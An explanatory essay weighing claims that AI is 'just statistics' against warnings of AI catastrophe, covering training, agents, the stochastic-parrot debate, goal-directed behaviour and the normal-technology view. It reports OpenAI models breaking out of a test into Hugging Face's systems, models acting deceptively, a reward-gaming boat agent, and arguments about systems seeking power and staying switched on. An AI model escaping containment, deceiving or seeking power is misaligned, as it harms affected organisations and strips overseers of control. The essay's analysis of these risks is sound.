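# Demystifying AI while warning that it could cause catastrophe

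## What are the two messages, and who sends them?

People who explain artificial intelligence (AI) to the public often give the *deflationary message* that AI is only a machine, only statistics or only a predictor of the next word. Other people, many of them employed by the companies that build AI, give the same public the *catastrophe warning* that it could cause mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control.

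Both messages circulated in the autumn of 2026, less than a month apart. The line under the headline of spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), by Norman Lewis, reads "Even the most advanced models cannot 'think', 'reason' or 'hallucinate' as humans do." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Someone who read both could fairly wonder how a thing that cannot think might kill everyone.

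### How a language model works, and how it becomes an agent

Most of the dispute concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defined them as systems trained on "string prediction tasks". Given some text, they estimate the probability of each possible next token, usually a word or part of a word.

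Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random. They feed it text and have it assign a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that followed. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. An automatic procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous collection of text. The fact that Paris is the capital of France ends up spread across the parameters because it improves the predictions, without anyone writing a rule for it.

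Language models grew from 340 million parameters in 2019 (BERT) to 175 billion a year later (GPT-3, trained on 570 gigabytes of text), according to a list by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. It keeps only its parameters after training and does not consult the training text as it writes.

After this stage, a network continues text, and it may well continue a question with five more questions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers. They also have people compare pairs of answers, and adjust the network towards the kind people prefer. Finally, they set it tasks with checkable results, such as a program that must pass its tests or a sum with a known solution, and raise the probability of the token sequences that led to success. After this last kind of training, the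 probabilities reflect what worked on those tasks as well as what a person would have written next. The 2021 definition describes the first stage well but barely covers the later ones.

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal without anyone approving each one. The surrounding program lists the tools in plain text, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file. When the model writes a tool call, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent asked to fix a bug might search the code, write a change, run the tests, see two fail and write a different change. The model is still choosing next tokens at each step, but its output now causes actions on a computer, and the results shape what it writes next. Its parameters stay fixed throughout. *Personal Statement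 on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, describes trained models as "literally frozen in deployment", learning only superficially after training. Anything an agent carries from one step to the next is in the running text or in files it has saved.

### The deflationary message

People were trying to demystify talking computers long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences back as questions. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, tried it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.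 His 1966 paper had already proposed a remedy, which was to explain a program's workings so plainly that it loses its magic and people see a set of procedures anyone can follow. His secretary's reaction casts doubt on that remedy, since she already knew that ELIZA was a program.

The parrots paper gave the message its modern slogan. Emily Bender, a linguist, Timnit Gebru, who had led work on AI ethics at Google, and two co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), a system that stitches together bits of language from its training data without any reference to meaning. They wanted to "reduce hype which can mislead the public and researchers themselves", and they worried that people see meaning where there is none and so trust machine-generated text too much. Much of the paper, though, is a warning about harms other than extinction. Bender,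 Gebru and their colleagues argued that the environmental costs of large models fall on the people least likely to benefit from them, that text scraped from the internet over-represents dominant viewpoints, and that developers were gathering datasets too big for anyone to document.

The "stochastic parrot" metaphor spread well beyond computer science. *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), a journal interview with Bender, discusses how it has affected popular and educational talk about AI. Bender has continued to sharpen the metaphor. In a public lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she compared asking a language model a question to asking a Magic 8 Ball, and said that when the output is correct, "that is just by chance". This is wrong as a claim about frequency, because training is meant to make the right continuation more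 probable than the wrong one, and a Magic 8 Ball has had no training. She would be right to say, more narrowly, that nothing in the first stage of training checks a sentence against the world.

*The AI Con*, the 2025 book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, shifted the criticism from the technology to the people selling it. Its subtitle is *How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want*, and a radio interview, Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), introduced it as a way to see through hype in workplaces, culture and healthcare. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use, in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, and has never named one coherent set of technologies. Protein-folding software, chess programs and chatbots are separate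 systems built for different purposes, she says, and the shared label creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn anything. She adds that scientists who speak earnestly of thinking machines draw on what their audiences remember from science fiction.

The third aim, besides curbing misplaced trust and exposing sales talk, is to keep companies responsible for their models. If a model is a product, whoever made it must answer for it. In *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻, Gebru's headline demand is that companies must not be excused because "the model got out of control".

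By 2026 these critics were also answering the catastrophe warning directly. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, wrote that friends, neighbours and relatives were coming to them with anxiety about an AI apocalypse, and offered a reading list to help them "stay grounded". The list quotes *The AI Con*'s description of the evidence for such scenarios as "thin", or even "nonexistent". Calming people down is therefore one purpose of the deflationary message for some of its best-known senders. They also charge that the warnings are a kind of advertising. Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, billed one podcast episode both as an account of what language models "actually are" and as an inquiry into whether the apocalypse is a marketing scheme.

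Eryk Salvaggio, a critic whose work that same reading list recommends, wrote in Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for systems made of agents. He prefers "stochastic flocks", which keeps the idea of randomness while adding coordination between agents.

### The catastrophe warning

The best-known version of the warning is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The sentence doesn't explain how extinction would happen or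 claim that AI thinks, wants or feels anything, so a signatory could believe that AI is nothing but statistics.

The organisers explained in a preamble that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might "open up discussion" (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). The press release also said it was crucial to address the harms AI was already doing, but the sentence people signed did not include this point.

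Three years later, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", chiefly because AI might soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace that work deliberately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described these as tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. Meta's chief scientist signed, although the company's leaders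 had not joined the 2023 warning.

The letter is milder than the 2023 statement. It names loss of control but never mentions death. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the letter was deliberately vague, and rightly so, because this let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity, called it soft-pedalling and said that engineers with comparable doubts about a bridge would close it. The signatories' comments were often blunter than their letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". A Google DeepMind researcher signing as Xerxes gave a more technical reason, that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when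 it matters.

It is hard to judge how well the letter represents the industry's views. thezvi passed on a tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that put signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google and DeepMind's combined. Those headcounts may well include many people who do no research, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, so the percentages don't measure how many researchers agree or disagree with the letter.

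News emerged over the summer that OpenAI's models had broken out of an internal test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) summarised the episode for a general audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in public. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, though not fake, and said that private companies should not be making the decision to pursue superintelligence alone.

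Hubinger replied the next day, agreeing with Coxon. He estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.) Other specialists give very different estimates, but his made news because of his job. A week later OpenAI declared that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026).

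Some of this is closer to the critics' views than either side tends to admit. Coxon does not want private companies to settle the matter among themselves, and Gebru does not want them to escape blame for what their products do, though the two disagree about what those products might become.

### Do public explanations really say "just statistics"?

Some people who demystify AI say outright that it is just statistics. In *The Convincing Machine*, a personal blog post, Martin (2026) describes a student who listened to an explanation of machine learning and was disappointed. "But that's just statistics", the student said. "Yes, my friend, it is," Martin answers. He calls AI "data and maths", then says that it is amazing. The phrase "just statistics" is easy to find in blog posts like this one, while material for schools is more careful and systematic.

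The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing-education charity, has gone furthest in turning the idea into rules for teachers. The Foundation's *The effects of anthropomorphisation on students' mental models of AI* (2025) tells them not to say "an AI", any more than they would say "a biology". It also tells them to replace "listens", "understands" and "creates" with words like "records", "processes" and "generates", and to mention the people involved, so that "the AI system learns" becomes "AI developers trained the system to…". In its sample description, a language model produces a response from words and phrases "predicted to be relevant". But in the same description the system compares each prompt with the vast dataset it was trained on, which no language model does by itself, and a pupil who learned this would picture a search engine.

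The guidance's reasons overlap with those of Bender and Gebru. Pupils who think of a system as human-like may defer to it, grow attached to it, or decide that it is magic and stop asking how it works. One reason bears more directly on the catastrophe warning. The guidance argues that believing machines think leads people to credit them with intentions, which intensifies "existing fears and misconceptions about the capabilities of these systems". It therefore aims partly to reduce fear, at least where the fear rests on a mistake. The guidance accepts that human-like language makes for better stories and helps younger children with some scientific ideas, such as the tides, but considers AI a bad case for it because people already take AI to be close to human intelligence.

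Other teaching materials use similar wording:

- The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *How anthropomorphism hinders AI education* explains that a person recognises a cat by its whiskers and ears, whereas a model processes pixels "to make predictions based on probabilities".
- Computing at School's *Teaching about AI and ML*, from a British teachers' network, reports a speaker's view that human beings are responsible for AI and that models are "just a tool we use".
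- *Early research themes for teaching about AI*, from the Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body, recommends verbs such as "detect" and "pattern-match" and favours the term "data driven" because it carries no suggestion of a mind.
- Hi, Bot's *Prediction is the core move*, a free lesson for children, says that most AI "comes down to one move", which is predicting what is likely. It adds that "likely is not the same as true".

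These are claims about how the machine works and which words suit it. Claims about what it cannot do go out of date quickly. On Hello World, a podcast for computing educators, a speaker said when Google's chatbot was still called Bard that such programs can be convincing "but they don't have human like capabilities", and pointed out that ChatGPT could not drive a car. That reassurance has aged badly, while "it predicts the next token" is as accurate about the basic mechanism as it ever was.

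Much public explanation of AI does not deflate it. *AI 101* (VandeHei, 2026), a guide for general readers on the news site Axios, begins its definition with "Computers doing things", which is about performance, and lists "misalignment" among the odd words that readers will meet. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, subtitled its 2017 report on machine learning "the power and promise of computers that learn by example". The Barbican, a London arts centre, called its 2019 exhibition *AI: More than Human*. Neither of these titles presents AI as only a machine, though titles prove little about the content.

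There seems to be no count of how often courses, exhibits and official guides present AI as "just statistics", so the claim that public engagement often does this rests on examples, which support only a weaker version of it. The blunt slogan appears mainly in blogs, opinion pages and some public lectures. British computing education, which is the best documented, usually teaches that AI is a tool that finds patterns and makes predictions, and that describing it in human terms is misleading. It also covers dangers, but on a smaller scale. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Educator guide AI safety* has sessions on personal data, media literacy and responsible use of AI tools, so "AI safety" means something quite different there than in Hubinger's post.

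The teenager might also be surprised that the same organizations and people can be involved in both messages. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Educator guide* says that the Foundation developed its six introductory lessons for 11- to 14-year-olds with Google DeepMind, whose chief executive signed the extinction statement. Individual writers combine the messages as well. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, tells readers to be afraid of AI agents, but also says that they are not living beings and cannot feel excitement, though they "can act as though they do". *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, lists ways in which language models fall short of people, such as the extraordinary amount of data they need. It grants that "the critics do have a point here", but argues that these shortcomings do little to limit the danger from continued progress.

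These writers evidently see no contradiction, and they may be right. Whether AI can be only a machine that predicts and still cause a catastrophe is a question of logic. But only evidence can show whether hearing that AI is just statistics makes readers take the warning less seriously, and whether hearing the warning makes them stop believing that AI is a machine.

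## Does "just statistics" mean that AI cannot be dangerous?

Someone who says that AI is just statistics may mean that it works by calculating probabilities, that it feels nothing, that it can't do very much, or that its makers should be held responsible for what it does. Any of these could be true while the others are false. A virus and a pocket calculator both lack feelings and understanding, but a virus can kill millions of people and a calculator is harmless. Whether calling AI "just statistics" contradicts the warning that it could cause catastrophe therefore depends on which claim the speaker means.

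| Claim | What it means | Must someone who warns of catastrophe deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | A language model calculates probabilities for the next token and picks one. | No. The same calculation can produce harmful or harmless actions. |
| No experience | The system feels nothing. | No. Only a warning about the suffering of AI itself would have to. |
| No understanding | Its words have no connection to the world or to anything it means to communicate. | No, unless "understanding" means being able to handle new problems, which is really a claim about ability. |
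| Limited abilities | It cannot do anything difficult enough to cause a catastrophe. | Yes, but only for the systems the warning is about, and those are mostly future ones. |
| No goals | It does not pursue anything. | Sometimes. A warning that AI will escape human control has to deny this in at least a behavioural sense. A warning about people misusing AI does not. |
| People are responsible | Developers and users must answer for what it does. | No, unless the speaker also means that people will always be able to control it. |

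Gebru's demand that companies answer for their models is about blame. It is compatible with the warning that AI could cause catastrophe, because a company can be responsible for a model that is still dangerous.

An AI's own goals matter for some catastrophes and hardly at all for others. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts the bad outcomes into overlapping groups. In one, people use AI for devastating cyberattacks or for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm. In another, AI itself disempowers people or harms them on a large scale. In a third, a few people use AI to concentrate power. A terrorist using an AI assistant supplies the goal himself and needs the assistant to be capable. Nielsen (2025) argued in a talk that the basic danger of superintelligence is the raw power it would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He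 thinks many people find the idea of AI escaping control implausible and then wrongly dismiss the whole risk.

Other warnings do depend on what the AI pursues. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls human extinction "the default outcome" unless governments step in to halt development. Its researchers worry about superintelligent systems with aims that nobody intended, so a listener who is sure that machines can't have aims has a reason to dismiss the warning.

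### Arithmetic and aims in a chess program

The philosopher Daniel Dennett began working on this problem in 1971, and his favourite example was the chess computer. He described three "stances" a person can take when predicting what something will do.

From the physical stance, you predict from the laws of physics and the state of the parts, which for a computer means voltages in chips. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the sums. From the design stance, you ignore the voltages, look at what the program tells the machine to do, and assume that it works as built. From the intentional stance, you treat the machine as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. (Researchers have since built videos on the three stances to test how each affects viewers.)

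Suppose that a simple chess program gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It scores a position by adding up its own pieces and subtracting its opponent's. For each move *m* it looks at every reply *r* the opponent could make, and assumes the worst one:

value(*m*) = the lowest score(*m*, *r*) over all replies *r*

It then plays the move with the highest value. Suppose the two sides have equal material and the program could take a pawn with its queen, but the opponent could then take the queen. That move is worth 1 − 9 = −8. A knight move that captures nothing and leaves the opponent nothing to capture is worth 0, so the program moves the knight.

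All of this is arithmetic. But someone who had never seen the code could have made the same prediction in a second, by reasoning that the program is trying to win and won't give up its queen for a pawn. They could do this in a position nobody had played before, and for a rival program with quite different code.

The design stance is still useful. This program looks only one reply ahead, so it will fall for any trap that takes longer than that to work. Without knowing about the code, you wouldn't expect this of a player who was trying to win. Dennett also recalled a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". That accurately summarized how the program played, even though no line of its code contained the thought.

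"It is only arithmetic" is a poor reply to "it is trying to win", because the second is a useful description of what the arithmetic achieves. Dennett thought you could use such a description without first settling what the machine is like inside. As Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains, what matters is whether treating a system as if it had plans or desires lets you predict what it will do, not whether it "really" has them.

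One objection is that this makes it too easy to attribute goals, since we could also say that a stone wants to reach the ground. But we can already predict everything the stone will do from gravity, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing. Attributing a goal to the chess program makes its moves much easier to predict, at least for anyone who can't do the whole calculation by hand.

### Harm without experience

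Behavioural agency means selecting actions that tend to bring about a goal, whether or not the system has experiences or a mind. It comes in degrees. A thermostat has very little, since it can only switch the heating on or off. A chess program has much more, but only within chess. A bug-fixing AI agent has it across a whole computer. You can check for it by blocking one route to the goal and watching whether the system finds another.

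The argument that such a system could do great harm without being conscious runs roughly as follows:

1. A program can choose between actions by calculating how well each serves an objective. Chess programs have done this for decades.
2. Actions do damage through their effects. If a program deletes a hospital's records, they are gone whether or not the program felt anything.
3. A system can end up pursuing something its developers did not intend. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, and ignored the finish line.
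4. Money, computing power, access to other systems and staying switched on help with almost any objective. A system that is good at finding ways to reach its objective will tend to find these.
5. If it gained enough of them, and people could not take them back, the result could be catastrophic.

This argument doesn't depend on AI having experiences, but it could still be wrong. The boat never tried to take over anything, and a system can be very good at a task without seeking power over the people who set it. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concentrates on whether AI systems will seek power, with less emphasis than some other writers put on AI rapidly improving itself or on a single actor dominating the world. A sceptic would do better to argue about whether capable systems will seek power, and whether people could stop them, than about whether those systems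 have experiences.

Even if an AI program only simulates having goals, its actions can have real effects. The philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood. The simulated fire is harmless because it isn't connected to anything that can burn, but developers deliberately connect AI agents to the world. An agent with access to a company's files can change them, just as a chess program can beat you, whether or not it has real goals.

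People have argued over whether "rogue" was the right word for the OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's systems, but the models got in whether or not the word fits.

### Do the usual arguments against machine minds work?

Some critics object even to this much talk of goals, because they think it assumes a mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examined two common ways of arguing that language models have no mental states in *Deflating Deflationism*. Two of the four work at Google, which has a commercial interest in how people see its chatbots, but their reasoning is easy enough to check.

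One argument that language models can't really reason is that they can make silly mistakes when someone changes a detail in a familiar puzzle. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash, and a surgeon can't operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given that answer even when the riddle was altered so that the mother died instead.

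Grzankowski and colleagues compare such failures with a mistake that people make. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. They have taken a shortcut on one question, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. Models' trouble with counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" has a simpler explanation. They receive chunks of words rather than separate letters. A large enough pattern of failures would still count against an ability, but a single failure is weak evidence.

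The other way to deny that a model has beliefs is to point to the mechanism behind its behaviour. On this view, the model is "just" predicting the next token or "just" multiplying matrices, so there is no need to mention beliefs. This argument works only if the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one and is better. It is hard to show that the two compete. We can explain what people do in terms of neurons, yet few of us conclude that people have no beliefs. Anyone who thinks that the mechanism rules out beliefs in a machine but not in a person needs to explain the difference. Critics who simply assume a difference are taking for granted what they set out to prove.

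The mechanical explanation isn't clearly better either. "It predicts the next token" fits every possible output, right or wrong, so we can't use it to predict what a model will be able to do. For example, predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" amounts to doing a small piece of logic. A system might learn to do that logic or might only pick up a superficial pattern, and it would be predicting the next token either way.

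The parrots paper argues instead that a model's training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", so training on it could not produce anything like communication. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model could learn to represent what people think and want because this helps it predict what they write, and that later training on people's preferences makes this more likely. Their reply is plausible, but it shows only that the critics have not ruled out the possibility. Researchers still have to investigate what a particular model has learned.

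Grzankowski and colleagues end up defending a limited view they call "modest inflationism". They think it can be legitimate to ascribe beliefs, desires and knowledge to a language model if these are defined in undemanding terms. A belief in this sense is an internal state that represents something and plays the usual part in producing behaviour. They are much more cautious about consciousness, and they accept that a model trained on human descriptions of feelings could produce such descriptions without having feelings. I think the weakest part of their case is how heavily they rely on people's habit of talking about chatbots as if they had minds. Developers train chatbots to converse like people, so people would probably talk about them this way whether or not they had minds. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that ELIZA's users could be fooled into treating it as if it had a mind.

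This gives little direct support to the catastrophe warning, since a system could have beliefs and desires in this thin sense and still be harmless. But goal-directed behaviour requires even less than beliefs and desires do, so if "it only predicts tokens" doesn't rule out beliefs, it doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour either.

### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more careful argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, a year before the parrots paper. They distinguish form, the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes, from meaning. Meaning, for them, is the relation between those expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, which usually concerns something outside language. A collection of text contains only the expressions, so they argue that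 meaning can't be learned from text alone, however long one studies it.

To illustrate this, Bender and Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting each person's replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It manages small talk well. Then the person at the other end describes a newly invented coconut catapult and asks for advice on building one, and later asks for help fending off a bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be unable to help, because it doesn't know what the words "coconut", "rope" and "bear" refer to.

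Promising a bigger model with more text doesn't answer the octopus argument, because the argument already allows the octopus any amount of intelligence and any number of messages. If the argument is right, the data never contained what is missing.

Anders Søgaard, a language technology researcher, replied in 2023 that the data might contain enough information to work out what words refer to. People use words in patterns that reflect how things in the world go together, and he argued that these patterns are regular enough to match words to things, much as you could match an unlabelled map to a coastline by its shape. How much can be worked out this way is still open to argument.

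A second reply is that developers no longer train on text alone. Bender and Koller allowed that a system could conceivably learn some meaning if its data connected language to something else. In one of their examples, a learner sees any amount of Java code but never what the code does when it runs. An AI agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message gets the information that learner lacked.

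Their predictions about performance have also fared badly. When they gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, its replies were useless. Today's chatbots give sensible advice, although plenty of text now discusses that example.

Bender could answer that a system which gives perfect advice about catapults still doesn't mean anything by it. That may be true, but then the lack of meaning doesn't limit what the system can do or protect anyone it might harm. It could even be a reason for alarm, if companies are handing decisions to systems that don't grasp what the decisions are about. "It doesn't understand" is reassuring only if it means that the system will fail at difficult things, which can be tested.

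### What AI had done by late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and related fields, including an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture, roughly, as the idea that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough.

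In one kind of puzzle, you are given a long list of variables and a set of rules. Each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one leaves only one allowed value for the other. If every rule can hold at once, you can solve the puzzle easily by guessing one value and following the rules from there. Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes intractable once a few rules have to fail. He proposed that, given enough possible values for each variable, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1 per cent can. Computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems.

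The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) described how his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, reacted to the paper. She had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper "horribly written", with citations that were often irrelevant, but she also said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". The bad writing might remind you of a parrot, but the new construction is much harder to explain as stitching together bits of old text. If "stitching together" can include making major discoveries, it is no longer a limitation.

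Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, using Anthropic's models, obtained a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. The original hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, used the slogan as a joke, then had to add a note for the many people who thought he meant it.

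Claims about what AI can't do were going out of date within months. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", though it acknowledged impressive results and mentioned that Anthropic had published an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. By late November there was a proof of the hypothesis. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who name a feat that would change their minds, see AI achieve it, and then name another.

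Theorems are an unusually favourable case, though. A computer can check a proof, which suits training that rewards checkable results. There is no such check for running a company or choosing a good research question. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and on tasks with checkable answers. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That result bears on the summer's open letter, which warned largely about AI automating AI research.

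So there are still limits, and people who study AI disagree about how long they will last. But you can't work out where the limits are from the fact that a system "predicts words", because that was just as true of GPT-2 as of the systems that proved these theorems.

### Doubting catastrophe on other grounds

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the catastrophe warning without relying on the claim that AI is "just statistics". They call AI a "normal technology", meaning something like electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but slowly and through people and institutions. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but doubt that catastrophe will follow.

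One argument concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes between developing new AI methods, building products with them, and people changing how they work. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories around them. The program AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken over two decades, because it isn't safe to let a car learn by crashing repeatedly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades too, which would give institutions time to adapt.

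The other concerns control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In the scenario that worries them least, a more capable AI gains more power and people then lose control of it. Many safety researchers assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they try to give those systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring that much power. They list ordinary engineering tools for this: limiting a system's access to what it needs, monitoring it, making its actions reversible, and adding circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong. They also give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents, which is close to what Gebru wants.

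They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the risk is zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or it wasn't, and more observations settled the matter. They think that research could do the same for AI. They also expect everyday testing to catch the worst systems early. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored the traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

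Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They mainly argued that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, so people can intervene at many points between a new capability and its effects. They thought this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself.

In September 2026 Narayanan still argued that people would remain a bottleneck, because so much work consists of tasks that nobody can specify well enough to hand over, and that this bottleneck keeps them in control. But he now wrote that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which AI carries out AI research on itself in a closed loop without people, could break that balance. He suggested that regulators should target it.

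The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of the pair's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that policymakers can set aside "speculative" risks. People who dislike AI hype can object to the label "normal" too, as Watters (2026) did in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on critical perspectives on AI in education.

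The evidence on diffusion is mixed. Narayanan notes that many companies went from hoping AI would write nearly all their code to having it do so in about a year, but that the benefits to software users are still unclear. Even if hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly, that would not hold back an attacker, who doesn't have to retrain a workforce or redesign a building first.

The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for the claim that risks arise at deployment, because it began inside a developer's own test. But better security at the organisations being attacked is the kind of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Their case is strongest if such defences can improve as fast as AI systems do, but it weakens if capable systems can do serious damage before anyone has decided to trust them.

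A speaker can consistently tell an audience that a language model calculates probabilities, feels nothing, may mean nothing by what it writes and is its maker's responsibility, and then warn them that systems of this kind could cause a catastrophe. But the speaker can't also say that such systems will never be able to do very much, or promise that people will always be able to stop them. If the warning is about losing control, the speaker also can't deny that these systems can pursue goals, at least in the way a chess program does. We can't conclude from the fact that a system does statistics that people will always be able to stop it, or that they won't.

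## Are catastrophe warnings a form of hype that distracts from present harms?

A warning can be perfectly logical and still do harm when people repeat it. Critics of the catastrophe warning complain about four effects in particular:

- It advertises AI, because anything that could end the world must be very powerful.
- It attracts investment.
- It encourages laws that favour the largest AI companies.
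- It draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing.

People tend to make these complaints together, but each needs its own evidence. Researchers have run large experiments on one part of the last complaint, whether warnings make ordinary people worry less about present harms, but they have barely tested the rest.

### Where "criti-hype" comes from

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) quotes Vinsel's definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics believe a company's boasts about its product and object only that something so powerful is bad.

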